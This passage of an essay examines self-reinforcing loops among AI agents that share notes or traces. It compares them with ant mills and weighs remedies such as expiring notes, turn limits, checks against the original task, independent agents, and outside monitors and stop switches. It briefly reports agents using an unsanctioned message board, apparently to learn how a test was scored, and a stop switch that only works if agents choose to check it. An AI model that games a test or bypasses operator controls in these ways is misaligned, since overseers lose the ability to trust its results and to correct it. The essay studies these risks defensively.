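where $\mu$ is the rate at which traces fade, $\alpha$ is the rate at which agents acquire memories, and $\langle k\rangle$ reflects how much they interact. Traces that fade faster need more agents to maintain them, just as a mill needs more ants if its scent evaporates faster. The predicted threshold was 0.23 agents per cell. On grids of 30 by 30 and 50 by 50 cells, agents with only traces scored about 35 to 40 percent higher than agents with memory at densities of 0.20 and above, or at least one agent for every five cells.

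The threshold is uncertain because Khushiyant tested no density between about 0.01 and 0.20 on these larger grids. Traces could have started to perform better anywhere in that range.

The higher score is also doubtful evidence that the agents did their job better. Agents with memory gathered more food at every density, while those with only traces scored higher on a combined measure that also rewarded exploration and coordination. The paper describes coordination events as movements guided by traces that agents agree on. An ant mill would score very well on coordination, because nearly every step follows scent that many ants have laid.

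### When shared traces are useful

Language-model agents can use traces to build things that none of them planned alone. In SwarmWorld, an experiment by Pal, Wang and Buehler (2026), hundreds of initially identical agents built devices in a simulated world and wrote programs to control them. According to Envisioning's summary, *SwarmWorld* (2026), some became explorers or builders and others maintained devices or coordinated the work, though nobody had assigned these roles. Agents reused devices mostly because they had come across them in the world rather than heard about them from other agents.

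By sharing, the groups developed a wider and more resilient range of devices than agents searching separately, even when the researchers took the best result from many separate searches. Searching separately was still competitive for finding the single best device. Downes (2026) quotes the paper's conclusion that interaction matters most for building and maintaining a "technological ecology".

Ants can make a useless trail more attractive just by walking on it, but the agents couldn't make a broken device useful by copying it many times, because the simulated world determined whether it worked.

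The technology company Cognizant describes a related simulation, TerraLingua, in which agents have limited lifespans but the things they make remain. Later agents build on these, and the groups develop shared norms and divide up work. Asterisk notes that written artifacts made information more stable only when later agents read and reworked them.

Coordination through traces can also serve a purpose that the people in charge don't want. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is about agents that used an unsanctioned message board, apparently to find out how a test was scored. Ants in a mill, by contrast, are not working toward any shared result.

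### Does a larger group behave differently?

A group of AI agents can settle on a different outcome just because it is larger. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a naming game. Two agents meet at random and each chooses one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. Nobody asks the whole group to agree, but nearly all groups end up using one word.

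To simulate thousands of agents, the researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible set of remembered encounters. They then drew the agents' choices from these probabilities. They used four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are now old.

Single GPT-4o agents chose the words "White" and "African" almost equally often. Groups of three settled on "African" 60 percent of the time, groups of ten 72 percent, groups of 100 about 98 percent, and groups of 1,000 every time. Interaction could also reverse a preference. Single Llama agents chose "straight" more often than "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

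Chance matters less in large groups. In the naming game, a small group's outcome depends heavily on its first few encounters, much as an early majority set the direction of Couzin and Franks's simulated mill. In a large group, these early accidents mostly cancel out, and a slight tendency in how the model responds to its memories decides the outcome. A trial with ten agents might therefore give mixed results even if a thousand agents would always do the same thing.

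The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so there is no general safe size. The agents met in pairs and left no shared traces, so this is evidence about group size rather than stigmergy. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a gap between individual and group preferences, not a conflict with human values.

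### Would it help if traces expired?

The evidence for remedies is mostly indirect, because researchers either included them in experiments on other questions or proposed them without testing them. To test them directly, researchers could put the same false note in many copies of a shared workspace, apply a different remedy to each, and measure how long the agents kept acting on the note.

Expiry dates would give files the decay that scent has naturally. Suppose $N$ agents each read a note $r$ times a day, and a fraction $p$ of readings lead to a new note that repeats the claim. If notes expire after $T$ days, each one produces on average

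$$R=N\,r\,p\,T$$

new notes. The claim dies out if $R$ is below 1 and spreads if it is above 1. With four agents, two readings a day each and a one-in-five chance of repeating the claim, each note leads to 1.6 new ones a day. Notes would have to expire within 15 hours to end the loop. An expiry time of a week would let it grow, and an expiry time of a few hours would also delete useful notes unless agents kept rewriting them.

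Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, gave groups of three language-model agents a shared text store that constantly decayed. The agents remembered nothing between turns, but they preserved information by repeatedly reading and recreating it. So decay doesn't necessarily remove what agents keep copying. The researchers used decay to see what the agents would preserve, not to break up loops.

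Designers could let important notes last longer, but this might keep false ones longer too. In Khushiyant's simulation, a memory of food loses half its strength in about 46 steps, while a memory of danger takes about 346, because threats tend to remain relevant. Gemini's false notes in AI Village were about danger, so a rule like this would have preserved them longest.

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes an alternative, a memory service that marks a note inactive when a newer one contradicts it, so old notes that are still true can stay. But in a loop where every new note agrees with the old ones, no note gets marked inactive. The service also records where each note came from, which could reveal that ten notes repeating a claim all go back to one agent.

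### Limits on turns and spending

A limit on turns can end a loop even if the agent doesn't notice the loop. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* allowed each agent 20 steps, then ended its run and counted it as a failure if the agent hadn't submitted an answer.

Such limits are widely available. LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two common toolkits for building agents, both offer them. Hou and colleagues found that developers still leave them out, set them badly, or put them in the wrong place. In one project, a command to stop ended only the inner loop that went through the model's tool requests, so the outer loop could keep calling the model.

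Early limits save a disproportionate amount of money. If each round adds $b$ tokens to a conversation and the program sends the whole conversation again every time, the model has to read

$$b\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens over $n$ rounds. With 500 new tokens a round, ten rounds come to 27,500 tokens and a hundred rounds to about 2.5 million. Reusing text that the model has already processed can lower the bill. In a mill, the cost of each lap falls as ants drop out, but here each round costs more than the last.

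A step limit also stops long tasks that are going well. If agents usually need 15 steps but sometimes need 40, a limit of 20 would make them fail the harder tasks. A higher limit would allow those tasks but let loops run longer.

A turn limit can also miss a loop that runs through the environment. The booksellers' programs changed their prices only about once a day, so each run could have been short and still contributed to the loop. A price ceiling would have worked better. The book started at about $135, so a ceiling of $200 would have stopped the rise on the second day. For agents that share files, the equivalent would be a weekly budget for the whole group or a limit on how often they can change the same file.

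### Checking the work against the original task

An agent could stop every so often and compare what it is doing with the task it was given. The original task should be stored where the agents can't edit it, because a summary in their shared notes could change along with everything else in the loop.

Frequent checks cost more, while infrequent ones let a loop run longer. Suppose a check costs as much as one ordinary step, agents check every $k$ steps, and a loop starts once every $L$ steps on average. If a check always detects a loop, the share of effort lost to checks and loops together is about

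$$\frac{1}{k}+\frac{k}{2L}$$

This loss is smallest when $k=\sqrt{2L}$. If a loop starts every 200 steps, agents should check every 20 steps and would lose about 10 percent of their effort. If loops were a hundred times rarer, they should check every 200 steps and would lose about 1 percent. Real checks will miss some loops and interrupt some useful work, so both figures understate the loss.

*Instant Software Factories* (2026) proposes giving this job to separate agents. Some agents report problems in a piece of software, others write fixes, and reviewers decide which changes to accept. The paper calls it an untested hypothesis that one prompt can set up this arrangement. Reviewers would need evidence from outside the shared notes, such as whether the repaired program runs. Without it, they could approve a mistake because several notes repeat it.

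Comparing current activity with the original request would not catch every loop. Ash and Flux's nine-day conversation would have passed this check because they were doing what someone had asked. The check would have caught the loop only if the request had included an end point.

### Keeping some agents independent

A few agents could work without reading the shared traces, then compare their results with the group's. Their conclusions would be independent evidence, which those of an agent that had read the traces would not be. Unlike an ant that leaves a strong trail, a single AI agent could persuade a whole group by explaining what was wrong.

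SwarmWorld gives some support for keeping part of the work separate, since agents searching in isolation could still compete for the best single device. But isolation removes the benefits of sharing. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, two agents each had half of a calculation. With a shared store, both found the answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in another, built separately. They never both found it when each had a private store. A group would need a mixture of shared and separate work, and neither experiment shows what proportion of agents should work alone.

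Separate files don't make agents fully independent if they run on the same model. Suppose three agents each make a mistake in 10 percent of cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be wrong in only 0.1 percent of cases. If they fail on the same cases, all three will be wrong in 10 percent, and the second and third agents will add nothing.

Mixing different models in a group might help. In the naming game, groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" over "his", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences. Flint and colleagues tested only groups made up of one model, so it is unclear whether a mixed group would correct these tendencies or settle on one of them.

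### Interruption from outside

A person or a separate program can stop a loop even if every agent in it judges that the work is going well. Gemini recovered in AI Village after staff stepped in, but this is only a partial example, because a single case with no comparison can't show whether it would have recovered by itself.

More formal ways to stop such loops have had little testing. In the reference version of the experiment on shared memory, another model monitored every step, and an operator could stop a run if that model raised an alert. It never raised one, so the experiment didn't test whether this would work. *Instant Software Factories* includes a stop switch that agents are meant to check before every change, but the switch works only if they check it. Taking away their permission to write files would work even if they didn't.

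Someone also has to notice the loop, and constant monitoring takes money and attention. Intervening quickly leads to more mistakes, such as Flux's shutdown over a false alarm.

A loop can resume after a pause if the traces that guided it remain. Fabre's caterpillars stopped during a cold night, then followed the same silk again in the morning. Similarly, if someone restarts a group of AI agents without correcting or deleting the notes that misled them, the agents may read those notes and begin the same loop again.
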